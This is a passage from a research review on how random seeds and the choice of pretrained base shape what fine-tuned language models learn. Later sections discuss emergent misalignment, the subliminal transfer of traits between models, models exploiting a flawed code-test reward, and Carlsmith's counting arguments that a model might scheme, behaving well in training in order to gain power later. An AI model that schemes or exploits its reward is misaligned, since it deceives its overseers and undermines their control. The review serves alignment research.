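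where v is a list of d adjustable numbers and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning scores 85%, for example, the restricted version has to reach 76.5%. The table gives estimates for two tasks, recognising paraphrases (MRPC) and duplicate questions (QQP).

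| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

Larger models also generally needed fewer directions in a wider comparison, though their pretraining differed too. In a more controlled test, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained one RoBERTa-base model themselves, and the number of directions it needed fell steadily as pretraining went on.

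The geometry suggests that a low intrinsic dimension means many solutions exist, not few. In three-dimensional space, a random line through a point will usually miss another line but hit a plane. Similarly, the larger the set of solutions, the fewer random directions a search needs to find one. If about 200 directions are enough in a model with hundreds of millions of weights, the set of solutions must extend through nearly all the other dimensions.

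Many of those solutions may compute almost the same function. Others may give the same answers on paraphrases but differ elsewhere. The intrinsic dimension can't show those differences because it depends only on the score for one task. The result also doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so few directions. Even if it did, a couple of hundred numbers would be more than enough to specify very different behaviours, since a single yes-or-no setting could determine whether a model asks permission before it acts.

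### Potentiality and actuality

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers an explanation for why such a small change can be enough. It proposes that a pretrained model already has the capacity to do many tasks ("potentiality"), and that fine-tuning mostly pushes the model into a state where it uses that capacity ("actuality").

They tested this on 18 language models with 0.5 billion to 27 billion weights. When LoRA changes a weight matrix by ΔW, it adds a vector to the layer's output that splits into two parts:

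ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

Here z(x) is the layer's input when the model reads text x, and μ is the average of z(x) over many texts. The first part is the same for every text. Keeping only this part preserved 85% of LoRA's gain on 17 tasks, and removing it still preserved 61%. So on these tasks, either part alone could produce most of the gain.

A trained "shift adapter", which adds one fixed vector per layer whatever the input, reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter used about 40,000 adjustable numbers, while LoRA used 9.2 million. Because the added vectors never vary, only the original network can distinguish one input from another.

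Fine-tuning can also add abilities that the original model lacks. The researchers trained two models to count the vowels in a list of invented words and give the remainder after dividing by three. With shift adapters, the models stayed near the chance level of 33%, but with a larger LoRA they reached 52% and 55%. The account therefore fits tasks whose component skills the model learned in pretraining, but not tasks like this one, which require a new ability.

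On this account, a thicket appears when the region of weights that puts a capacity to use is wide enough for random noise to land in it. To test this, Gröger and colleagues made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise levels, kept the best 20 and tested them on 64 new questions. They counted a copy as an expert if it gained at least 10 percentage points and still wrote fluently. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. For nine other behaviours, such as copying the input, applying a cipher and answering in French, they found experts in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour. Experts appeared in 0% of the combinations with the narrowest measured regions and 17% of those with the widest, which supports their explanation.

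Density did not rise with size in this test. On GSM8K, 87% of the selected copies were experts for a 3-billion-weight model, 25% for a 7-billion-weight model from the same family and 12% for a newer 27-billion-weight model. The researchers adjusted the noise for how strongly it disturbed each model, which removes one problem with Gan and Isola's comparison. But stronger models have less room to gain 10 points, so this result doesn't refute the original trend.

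Gradient training gave more consistent results than the noise did. LoRA and the shift adapter, trained separately, pushed activations in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 on the 17 tasks, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA with random weights. For the nine behaviours, blends of shift adapters trained from different seeds typically kept 99% of the gain. The noisy experts resembled the trained models much less, with a median similarity of 0.23. But these measurements concern the behaviour that training targeted, and a shift adapter is far more constrained than ordinary fine-tuning, so runs could still differ on unfamiliar inputs.

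### Many solutions with mostly shared behaviour

A huge number of different solutions can lie close to a pretrained model and still behave alike most of the time. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each altered copy changes its answers to a different set of 40. There are more than 10⁷⁰ such sets, and so potentially as many distinct solutions. Any two copies would still agree on at least 92% of the questions, because each keeps 960 of the original's answers.

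Whether the remaining disagreements matter depends on what they are about, because models can specialise in different tasks without differing in goals. One copy may be better at arithmetic and another at chemistry, though both would use their skills for the same ends. A scheming model and an honest one could also earn identical scores on all seven of Gan and Isola's tasks. Gröger and colleagues tested some behaviours that come a little closer to differences in character, including talking like a pirate and acting as a grumpy critic. In all 18 models, random noise produced no experts at these two behaviours or at answering in French. Training a shift adapter on 400 examples increased all three behaviours on average, so fine-tuning can reach behaviours that random sampling of the neighbourhood misses.

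## How much depends on which pretrained model one starts from

Fine-tuning runs that start from one base model all share the same pretraining run, so researchers have to compare several base models to find out how much the random choices in pretraining matter.

The total variation splits into two parts. Write y for some measurement of the finished model and B for its base:

Var(y) = E_B[Var(y | B)] + Var_B(E[y | B])

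The first term is the average variance among runs from the same base, and the second is the variance among the bases' averages.

Suppose agents fine-tuned from three pretrained models ask permission before 10%, 10% and 40% of risky actions on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points among agents that share a pretrained model. The overall average is 20%, so the variance between pretrained models is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3 = 0.02. The variance within each is 0.02² = 0.0004, one-fiftieth as large. A team that fine-tuned only the first model, however many times, would see results clustered around 10% and miss nearly all of the variation.

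If the team instead averaged over k randomly chosen bases with these variances, and fine-tuned each one n times, the variance of its estimate would be 0.02/k + 0.0004/(kn). A hundred fine-tuning runs from one base would give a typical error of 0.14, while one run from each of ten bases would give 0.045. But the second plan requires ten pretraining runs instead of one.

### BERT pretrained 25 times

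In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, then fine-tuned each of the 25 models five times per task. On ordinary MNLI test pairs, two fine-tuned models disagreed on 6.4% of answers if they started from the same pretrained model and 9.9% if they didn't. On the misleading pairs in HANS, the figures were 11.7% and 18.1%.

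The gap is wider on the unfamiliar pairs in percentage points, as Sellam and colleagues stress, but a shared base removed about 35% of the disagreement in both cases. For a question with two possible answers, the rate at which independent runs disagree is exactly twice the variance of the answer. About 65% of the variance in individual HANS answers therefore arises within bases and 35% between them. This split is far from the fifty-to-one example, and it fits the wide spread that McCoy and colleagues found among copies of a single BERT.

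The choice of pretrained model seems to matter more for some broader tendencies. Researchers trained small classifiers to work out whom a pronoun refers to, using representations from different pretrained BERT models as input. They measured the correlation between each classifier's gender associations for 60 occupations and the actual share of men and women in those jobs. Accuracy was about the same for every BERT model, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

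The averages of five classifiers per pretrained BERT model had a spread of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if the choice of pretrained model had made no difference. The ratio of the two variances is about 4.8, where 1 would mean the choice had no effect and 5 would mean it determined everything. Because of rounding, the true ratio could be as low as 3.6, but the pretrained model would still account for about two-thirds of the variance. However, BERT's weights stayed frozen in this experiment, so the later training had less chance to change the result than ordinary fine-tuning would.

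Sellam and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation by continuing to pretrain each base on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, but two of the original bases differed by 0.20 when the researchers trained 25 classifiers on each. One of those two stood out among the five bases they examined closely. A team that compared one ordinary base with one treated base could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the treatment.

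### A lottery over representations

The most detailed measurement of the variance between base models comes from a much smaller model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained a six-layer transformer 278 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The training text gave geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identified each city only by an ID number, so a model had to learn the map from these facts.

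The researchers then fine-tuned every base on the new task of giving the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalisation test mixed cities from both groups, and answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. A model could do well on this test only if it had placed both groups on one map.

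The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10, and models whose pretraining never related the two groups scored up to 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as real generalisation. By that standard, 62 of the 278 base models succeeded, and only three reached 0.40.

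Ordinary measurements did not reliably identify the successful bases. The median accuracy on unmixed questions was 0.89, and models that failed to generalise did about as well on them as models that succeeded. Lower pretraining loss was only weakly associated with better generalisation. Two of the 27 bases with the lowest loss scored above 0.30, about as many as would be expected among 27 chosen at random. Scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 when the losses were matched almost exactly, by taking each run at the point where it first reached a loss of about 0.96.

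The researchers fine-tuned seven pretrained models 14 times each, and the choice of model accounted for 90% of the variance in results. This figure is inflated because they chose the seven models to span the full range of results. With 43 models chosen at random and fine-tuned ten times each, the share was 74%. The standard deviation was 0.036 between models and 0.021 between runs from the same model.

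The effect of the fine-tuning seed also depended on the base model. One of the best bases always scored between 0.34 and 0.45, and the two worst never exceeded 0.10, but one in the middle ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. Someone who fine-tuned only one base could therefore conclude either that the outcome hardly varies or that it varies widely, depending on the base they chose.

Good results seemed to depend on the particular combination of initial weights and data order. The researchers took the initial weights and data orders of ten runs and pretrained a model with every new pairing of the two. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights.

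### Copying a representation or a behaviour

Yang and Park call pretraining a lottery over representations, because they think the internal map that a run happens to form determines how well it can later generalise. They tested this by changing the map directly. When they supplied each city's true coordinates inside the network throughout training, accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Supplying the coordinates of the wrong cities left it at 0.17. (This experiment used a somewhat different training set-up, so these scores aren't comparable with the others.)

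They also copied representations from a good base, the teacher, into two poor ones. While a poor base continued training on ordinary pretraining text, they added a penalty

‖h₅(x; w) − h₅(x; w_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the activation after the fifth layer. They kept the penalty on during fine-tuning, and the two poor bases reached 0.28 and 0.27. For comparison, they trained the same bases to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. This raised the rate at which teacher and student chose the same token from 81% to 83% or 84%, but generalisation stayed at 0.07.

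Copying the representation at least partly transferred an ability that matching outputs on familiar text did not. But the copied map didn't last when the researchers removed the penalty before fine-tuning. One of the poor bases reached 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10.

How good a base looks also depends on the fine-tuning method. Yang and Park fine-tuned all 278 bases again, this time with a penalty on changing their own fifth-layer representations. Under ordinary fine-tuning, bases with a poor map had still learned the unmixed questions by distorting it. With the penalty, many could no longer learn even those. The researchers then used 274 bases as teachers, copying each in turn into one poor base. The poor base's score correlated at 0.70 with how well each teacher had generalised under the penalty. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the teachers' scores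 under ordinary fine-tuning did not predict the gains.

### The check on Pythia

Yang and Park repeated part of the work on the public Pythia pretraining runs, ten with 160 million weights and ten with 410 million. They taught the models facts such as which city an invented person lived in and which country that city was in. They tested the models by asking which country a person lived in, using people whose two facts the models had never had to combine.

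After fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller base models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. The range is wider at the larger size, but each figure comes from one fine-tuning run per base, so the ranges combine differences between bases with variation between fine-tuning runs.

Copying a strong base model's representation into the weakest small one raised the weak model's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that held the weak model near its own representation, with no teacher, reached only 0.26. At 410 million weights, copying from late layers beat the same control in 22 of 24 settings, but copying from early layers gave no benefit. One of the two teachers at this size had scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range, and was strong only under restricted fine-tuning.

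So the copying result extends to small language models, but the 74% figure does not. It comes from a six-layer model, an artificial world and a task that most bases failed. A larger model, or one with more varied data about the cities, might form a single map every time, which would shrink the share due to the base. Yang and Park also found no property of the representation that reliably identifies a good base.

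### Traits that pass between related models

The choice of pretrained model can also change what a model learns from the same fine-tuning data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that appears unrelated to the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original work by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher model passed on its preference for an animal through data from which the researchers had removed every mention of that animal. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights.

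A simple version of their theory shows why shared weights could matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights w, and the teacher has since changed by a small amount δ. On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the output at w. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference (with a factor of one half), its weights change by η(g·δ)g. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

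η(g·δ)² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever x is about. If the student starts from other weights, its gradient is different, and this is no longer guaranteed.

Several later experiments support the restriction to a shared base. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a model that learned to count letters and then answered unrelated questions. A student from the same base became better at counting letters after training on those answers. A Nemotron student, from a different base, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of whether three animal preferences transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model, in both directions. The largest rise over the untrained student was 1.3 points, and most scores fell.

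But a shared base isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on number sequences from teachers with an animal preference. They counted how often a student was more likely to name the animal than every control student was. The control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives their results for Pythia models with 160 million weights.

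| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order (the same base) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even 19% is far more than chance would produce. Still, the typical gain was tiny compared with that between copies of the same base, which may explain why smaller experiments found no effect. Tang and colleagues also tested OLMo models that differed in initial weights, training text or both. Transfer was again strongest between models with the same base, but sharing only the training text worked slightly better than sharing only the initial weights, so it isn't clear which part of a shared history matters most.

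Subliminal learning can be fragile even when teacher and student share a base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate sizes of LoRA adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as fine-tuning, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. The title overstates the case, since Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia. But the results of Nief and colleagues give good reason to doubt that models from the same base will always pass traits to one another.

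### What a starting point makes hard to learn

A network's starting weights are one source of its inductive bias. Researchers can choose this bias through meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that suit a whole family of problems. Such weights can greatly reduce the usual performance differences between network designs, though networks still generalise poorly on problems far from those used in the search. Pretraining also biases the network towards some solutions, though it isn't a search for good starting weights in the same sense.

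That bias can be hard to undo. Yang and Park pretrained some models on text that never related cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere, and these models formed two separate maps. They then trained these models further on the missing statements, but none of 25 runs generalised to mixed questions. Copying the representation from a model with a joint map worked, so the network could represent the solution even though this further training didn't reach it.

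Pretraining can also hold back performance on the new data. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained from scratch on Python code with models first pretrained on ordinary text. Models with about a million weights did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of code. But with little code, pretraining helped greatly. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of code, it helped about as much as adding 1,000 times that amount of code.

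Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining has left the weights in a state from which they adapt poorly. The small pretrained models stayed behind even with 10 or 100 times as much code as it would normally take for more data to stop helping. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) reports a similar crossover in models of molecules, where pretrained networks fell behind others once the fine-tuning set was large enough.

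Hernandez and colleagues did not try to cure the problem with better training settings, and they say large models might behave differently. Their fitted formula also suggests that the benefit of pretraining lasts longer in larger models. While code is scarce, the effective amount of data gained from pretraining is

D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of code, N is the number of weights and k is a constant. Ten times as much code reduces the ratio of D_T to D_F by a factor of about 6.6, but ten times as many weights raises it by a factor of about 2.4. This describes how much a base helps on average. Measuring how much the choice of base matters would require repeating the comparison with several pretraining seeds.

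## What the small-model results imply for frontier training

Most of the evidence so far comes from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time. Newer studies have repeated the later stages of training on models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights. They suggest that frontier runs would agree more closely than small ones on ordinary text and on whatever the reward measures. There is much less reason to expect agreement in situations the training data don't cover.

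### A 35-billion-weight model fine-tuned three times

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek before answering Greek questions. They did most of their comparisons on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, so about 4 billion of its about 36 billion weights are active at a time. The researchers spent weeks comparing data sets and training recipes before they retrained one version, changing only the random seed.

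The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers had measured. All three models answered the same questions, and the researchers always took the most probable next token, so the gap comes from training.

Most of the drop in the low run was in logic, where it scored 35.6 and the others scored about 55. If the overall score is a plain average of the three subjects, logic accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points between the low run and the average of the other two. In the logic questions, a model labels each statement true, false or unknown, and the researchers attribute the swings to where it draws the line between "true" and "unknown". In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements a model recognised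 from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other two classes. The seed seems to have changed the model's default answer more than its ability to reason. The low run also omitted the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

Other properties varied little between the three models. All three reasoned in Greek, which the original model had not done in any of 1,000 attempts, and their typical reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. The language measure was at its maximum in every run, which left it little room to vary, so the lengths are better evidence of stability. These properties likely varied less because every example in this version's training data showed reasoning in Greek, while few settled how sure a model should be before it calls a statement true.

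Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Training may also go wrong in occasional runs rather than vary steadily across all of them. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, and they don't know whether a mixture-of-experts design makes results depend more on the seed.

### Seeds and emergent misalignment

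Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. It is a useful test here because the fine-tuning data contain nothing about those questions.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code. The models had 4 billion to 671 billion weights, and all but one were trained with two seeds. The copies completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10. The effect is how much lower the copy trained on insecure code scored than the copy trained on secure code.

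Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. Three other models showed one with a single seed. This doesn't establish that chance decides whether those three become misaligned, because an effect can be significant in one run and not in another even when the two runs differ little. For example, the effects for Llama-3.1-70B were 0.99 and 2.06. The first had a p-value of 0.051, which implies a standard error of about 0.5. If the second run's standard error was similar, the gap between the two effects is only about 1.5 times its own standard error.

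Results from the two seeds differed most clearly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein classed as unaffected. Training it on insecure code lowered its score by 0.33 with one seed and raised it by 0.37 with the other, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Both changes are small on a ten-point scale, though.

The two seeds showed no sign of giving closer results in larger models. The average gap between them was 0.46 points for the five models with 30 billion weights or fewer, 0.67 for the three between 70 and 120 billion, and 0.83 for the three largest. The rise could easily come from noisier measurements and from the larger effects in big models, which leave more room for a gap. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the effect grew with size, but warn that a couple of very large models could account for this correlation.

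Seeds also seemed to change the order in which a model learned things. The researchers looked for the last checkpoint at which a model trained on insecure code was still about as truthful as one trained on secure code. In one run of the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek base model, this was step 20, after the model had fully learned to write insecure code. In the other run it was step 3, when the model had learned only 6% of the task. Stopping early could have preserved truthfulness in a model that had learned the task in the first run, but not in the second. This hints at path dependence in a very large model, though it rests on two runs and on a significance test at each checkpoint.

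Some results point towards a narrower set of outcomes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to reach different solutions to one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that was better aligned on unrelated questions and had a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores on particular questions from the activations those questions produced before the narrow fine-tuning. So the starting model may determine much of how the training generalises, although better solutions could be reachable even though they didn't find one.

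The misalignment measurements are fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Two seeds could therefore produce the same overall rate through different behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is also highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

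### Reinforcement learning repeated with new seeds

Scores after reinforcement learning can be quite consistent. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights to solve programming problems, using three versions of the reward and three seeds for each. At each size, every run started from the same fine-tuned model. The standard deviation of the share of problems solved was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the smaller models and at most about 0.5 for the larger ones.

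The larger models varied more in how they failed. When the reward required a program to pass every test, they wrote wrong or crashing programs for 49.0% of the hard problems, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across seeds. The evaluation had only about 123 hard problems, so part of this variation may come from randomness in generating the answers.

The reward affected the results much more than the seed did. Models that only had to pass the tests with small inputs to earn their reward exceeded the time or memory limit on 17.3% of hard problems, compared with 8.7% for models that had to pass every test. The standard deviations were only 1.3 and 0.9 points, so the flaw in the reward produced much the same fault in every run.

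The evidence from smaller models is mixed. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes three runs of an agent with 8 billion weights that were nearly identical, though one used a different learning rate. Their scores differed by about 1.6 points on benchmarks close to the training tasks and 2.0 points on less familiar ones. It attributes most of the variation on individual benchmarks to the limited number of test attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports three runs training an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each run closely predicted performance over the next 8,000, but only on held-out problems like those in training.

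By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between reinforcement learning runs. That is at least ten times the spread in the 32-billion-weight programming models, so the spread depends heavily on the set-up and the test. With a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers would need about 99 runs of each version to establish a 2-point improvement.

Identical results across seeds can also come from a bug. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that several methods each got the same score with every seed because the code never passed the seed to the part that orders the data. After the fix, the standard deviation across seeds in retrained models with 1.5 billion weights ranged from 0.22 points for one method to more than 1.7 for others.

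### The evidence by model size

The table puts these results beside earlier ones.

| Weights | Study | What researchers compared | Shared base? | Like the training data? | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (six layers) | Yang and Park | Angles between cities | No | No | 43 points |
| 14–410 million | Fehlauer and colleagues | Next-token predictions | No | Yes | Smaller in larger models |
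| 110 million | McCoy and colleagues | Ordinary sentence pairs | Yes | Yes | 1.2 points |
| 110 million | McCoy and colleagues | Misleading sentence pairs | Yes | No | 50 points |
| 110 million | Sellam and colleagues | Misleading sentence pairs | No | No | 18.1% of answers differ |
| 300 million | Kim and colleagues | Loss on ordinary text | No | Yes | 0.008 nats (standard deviation) |
| About 1 billion | *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | Harmful answers | Yes | No | 0.73 to 0.82 |
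| 1.3 billion | Allen-Zhu | Language benchmarks | No | Partly | Up to 9 points |
| 8 billion | *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Agent tasks | Yes | Both | 1.6 and 2.0 points |
| 32 billion | Zheng and colleagues | Programming problems solved | Yes | Yes | About 0.5 points or less (standard deviation) |
| 35 billion | Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Greek questions | Yes | Yes | 7.7 points |
| 671 billion | Schreiber and Goldstein | Misaligned completions | Yes | No | Effects of 3.06 and 4.42 |

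These figures are not directly comparable. Unless marked otherwise in the table, a spread in points is the gap between the best and worst run, which grows with the number of runs. Three runs from a normal distribution typically span about 1.7 standard deviations, while 100 runs span about 5. The 50-point spread for McCoy and colleagues therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, about twice that of the Greek models.

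None of the studies in the table repeats pretraining above 1.3 billion weights, so they can't show how much repeating it would change the results for larger models. The largest off-distribution comparison has only two seeds per model. If none of n independent runs shows a bad outcome, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so even after 30 clean runs the rate could be one in ten.

The compute required explains much of this. In one experiment with a 32-billion-weight model, Zheng and colleagues used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours per full-length run, or roughly 11,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning alone.

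### Whether larger models make more consistent errors

A single model can also be inconsistent with itself. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

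An incoherence of 0 means that a model makes the same errors every time, and 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction.

In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Longer reasoning was associated with more incoherence in every model they measured. They also trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as these transformers grew.

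Incoherence can rise without behaviour becoming more erratic. If a larger model lowers squared bias from 0.30 to 0.06 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though its answers vary less.

More importantly, Hägele and colleagues measured variance within fixed models, not between training runs. Suppose developers want agents that always ask permission before a risky action. If every run produces an agent that asks 60% of the time, each agent is incoherent but the runs agree. If 60% of runs produce an agent that always asks and the rest produce one that never does, no agent is incoherent but the outcome depends entirely on the run. The results therefore can't show whether frontier training always produces the same tendencies. They do imply that researchers comparing two models on long tasks need many attempts from each, or they may mistake one model's inconsistency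 for a difference between seeds.

### What changes at the frontier

Scaling up probably makes models more alike in their average predictions. The evidence for this is fairly good up to 410 million parameters but weak for behaviour after fine-tuning. Larger BERT models disagreed more between fine-tuning seeds, the larger programming models varied less, and the gaps in emergent misalignment did not shrink. Training runs with different seeds can also split into groups on harder abilities that only larger models begin to learn.

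There is good reason to expect more data to make training runs agree on facts and skills that are rare in a small data set but common in a huge one. Data per weight is a less reliable guide, since the largest Llama 3 model had far less data for its size than the small models in which Fehlauer and colleagues saw convergence. Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the comparison. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has nine times as many training tokens per active weight as per total weight, and nobody has shown which ratio matters for agreement between seeds.

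Developers usually build many versions of a frontier model from one very expensive pretraining run. There are strong reasons to expect this to make the versions more alike. But it doesn't narrow the range of models the whole process could produce, because the pretraining run is a single draw from what Yang and Park call a lottery over representations. Fixing one source of chance wouldn't remove the lottery. When Kim and colleagues changed only the initial weights of their 300-million-weight models, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 nats. It was 0.0072 when they changed only the data order and 0.0082 when they changed both, so either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together.

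Long reinforcement learning should make runs more alike in whatever the reward measures. The programming experiments support this, and so does a later stage of the Greek study. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave one of their models reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy, the share of answers without the requested final line, one of the properties that had varied most between seeds, fell from 24% to 2.5%. Reasoning in Greek, which the reward did not measure, stayed at 98%. When two ways of acting earn the same reward, feedback could instead make runs diverge, but researchers have little direct evidence of this from repeated runs of large models.

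The strongest reason to expect that frontier training can still reach many different solutions is that its fine-tuning data cover only a tiny share of the situations a model could face. The emergent misalignment experiments show how much coverage matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, which is close in subject to many of their test sentences, all 12 became measurably misaligned. Fine-tuning on insecure code, which has little to do with those sentences, had a significant effect in only 7 of 23 runs. Most of that variation was between different models, so it is clearer evidence that the outcome depends on the starting model than that it depends on the seed.

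The base model may also fill these gaps the same way every time, so that missing data would not make runs differ. That is reasonable to hope for when several fine-tunings share a base, but a different base may fill the gaps differently. In their final recipe, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained four models on examples in which the reasoning was always in the language of the question. On Greek questions, all four reasoned in Greek 97% to 98% of the time. When asked to reason in English about Greek questions, which the examples did not cover, the Qwen model complied 45% of the time and OpenAI's Gpt-OSS 63%, but neither of NVIDIA's two Nemotron models ever did. Each model was trained only once, so some of this difference could be due to the seed.

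## What a smaller set of solutions does to counting arguments for scheming

Counting arguments for scheming start from the number of goals that would lead a model to behave well in training. If training can reach only a few of those goals, their total number is a poor guide to which one a model will end up with. But a smaller set of reachable goals doesn't by itself make scheming less likely.

### The strict counting argument

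Carlsmith assumes that a trained model pursues goals and understands how its training works. What he calls the strict counting argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Behaving well in training is a good strategy for gaining power later, which would help with almost any long-term goal.
2. A very wide range of long-term goals would therefore lead a model to earn high reward.
3. A non-schemer needs a much more specific goal to earn high reward, such as wanting the gold coins that developers reward.
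4. Among models that earn high reward, schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers.
5. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Whether scheming is a good strategy doesn't depend on how many solutions training can reach. Carlsmith has a separate doubt about whether behaving well would stop training from changing a schemer's goal, as the usual argument for scheming assumes. Once a model behaves well whatever its long-term goal is, the goal no longer affects its reward, so further training might change it anyway.

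The comparison of numbers requires the training data to leave the model's goal open, so it concerns compatible solutions. The conclusion also requires something about reachable solutions, because it moves from numbers to probabilities. The odds that training produces a schemer are

odds = (N_S / N_N) × (p_S / p_N)

where N_S and N_N are the numbers of compatible schemers and non-schemers, and p_S and p_N are the average probabilities that training reaches any one of them. Counting gives only the first ratio. The strict argument treats the second as 1.

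There are two ways to defend counting arguments for scheming. One is to claim that training selects among compatible solutions more or less at random, so runs with different seeds should produce models with many different goals. The other is to say that training favours some solutions, but we don't know which, so we should treat every solution as equally likely to be the favourite. This second defence allows that training could produce the same model every time. Evidence that runs agree would therefore count against the first defence but not the second.

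Carlsmith doubts that either defence works, since schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which of them training produces. He supposes, for illustration, that there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, about 100 steps are enough to overcome this imbalance, and a very large run may have a million. But the steps have to favour non-schemers, because removing half of each kind of goal leaves the ratio unchanged.

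### The hazy counting argument

Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the "hazy counting argument". On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously.

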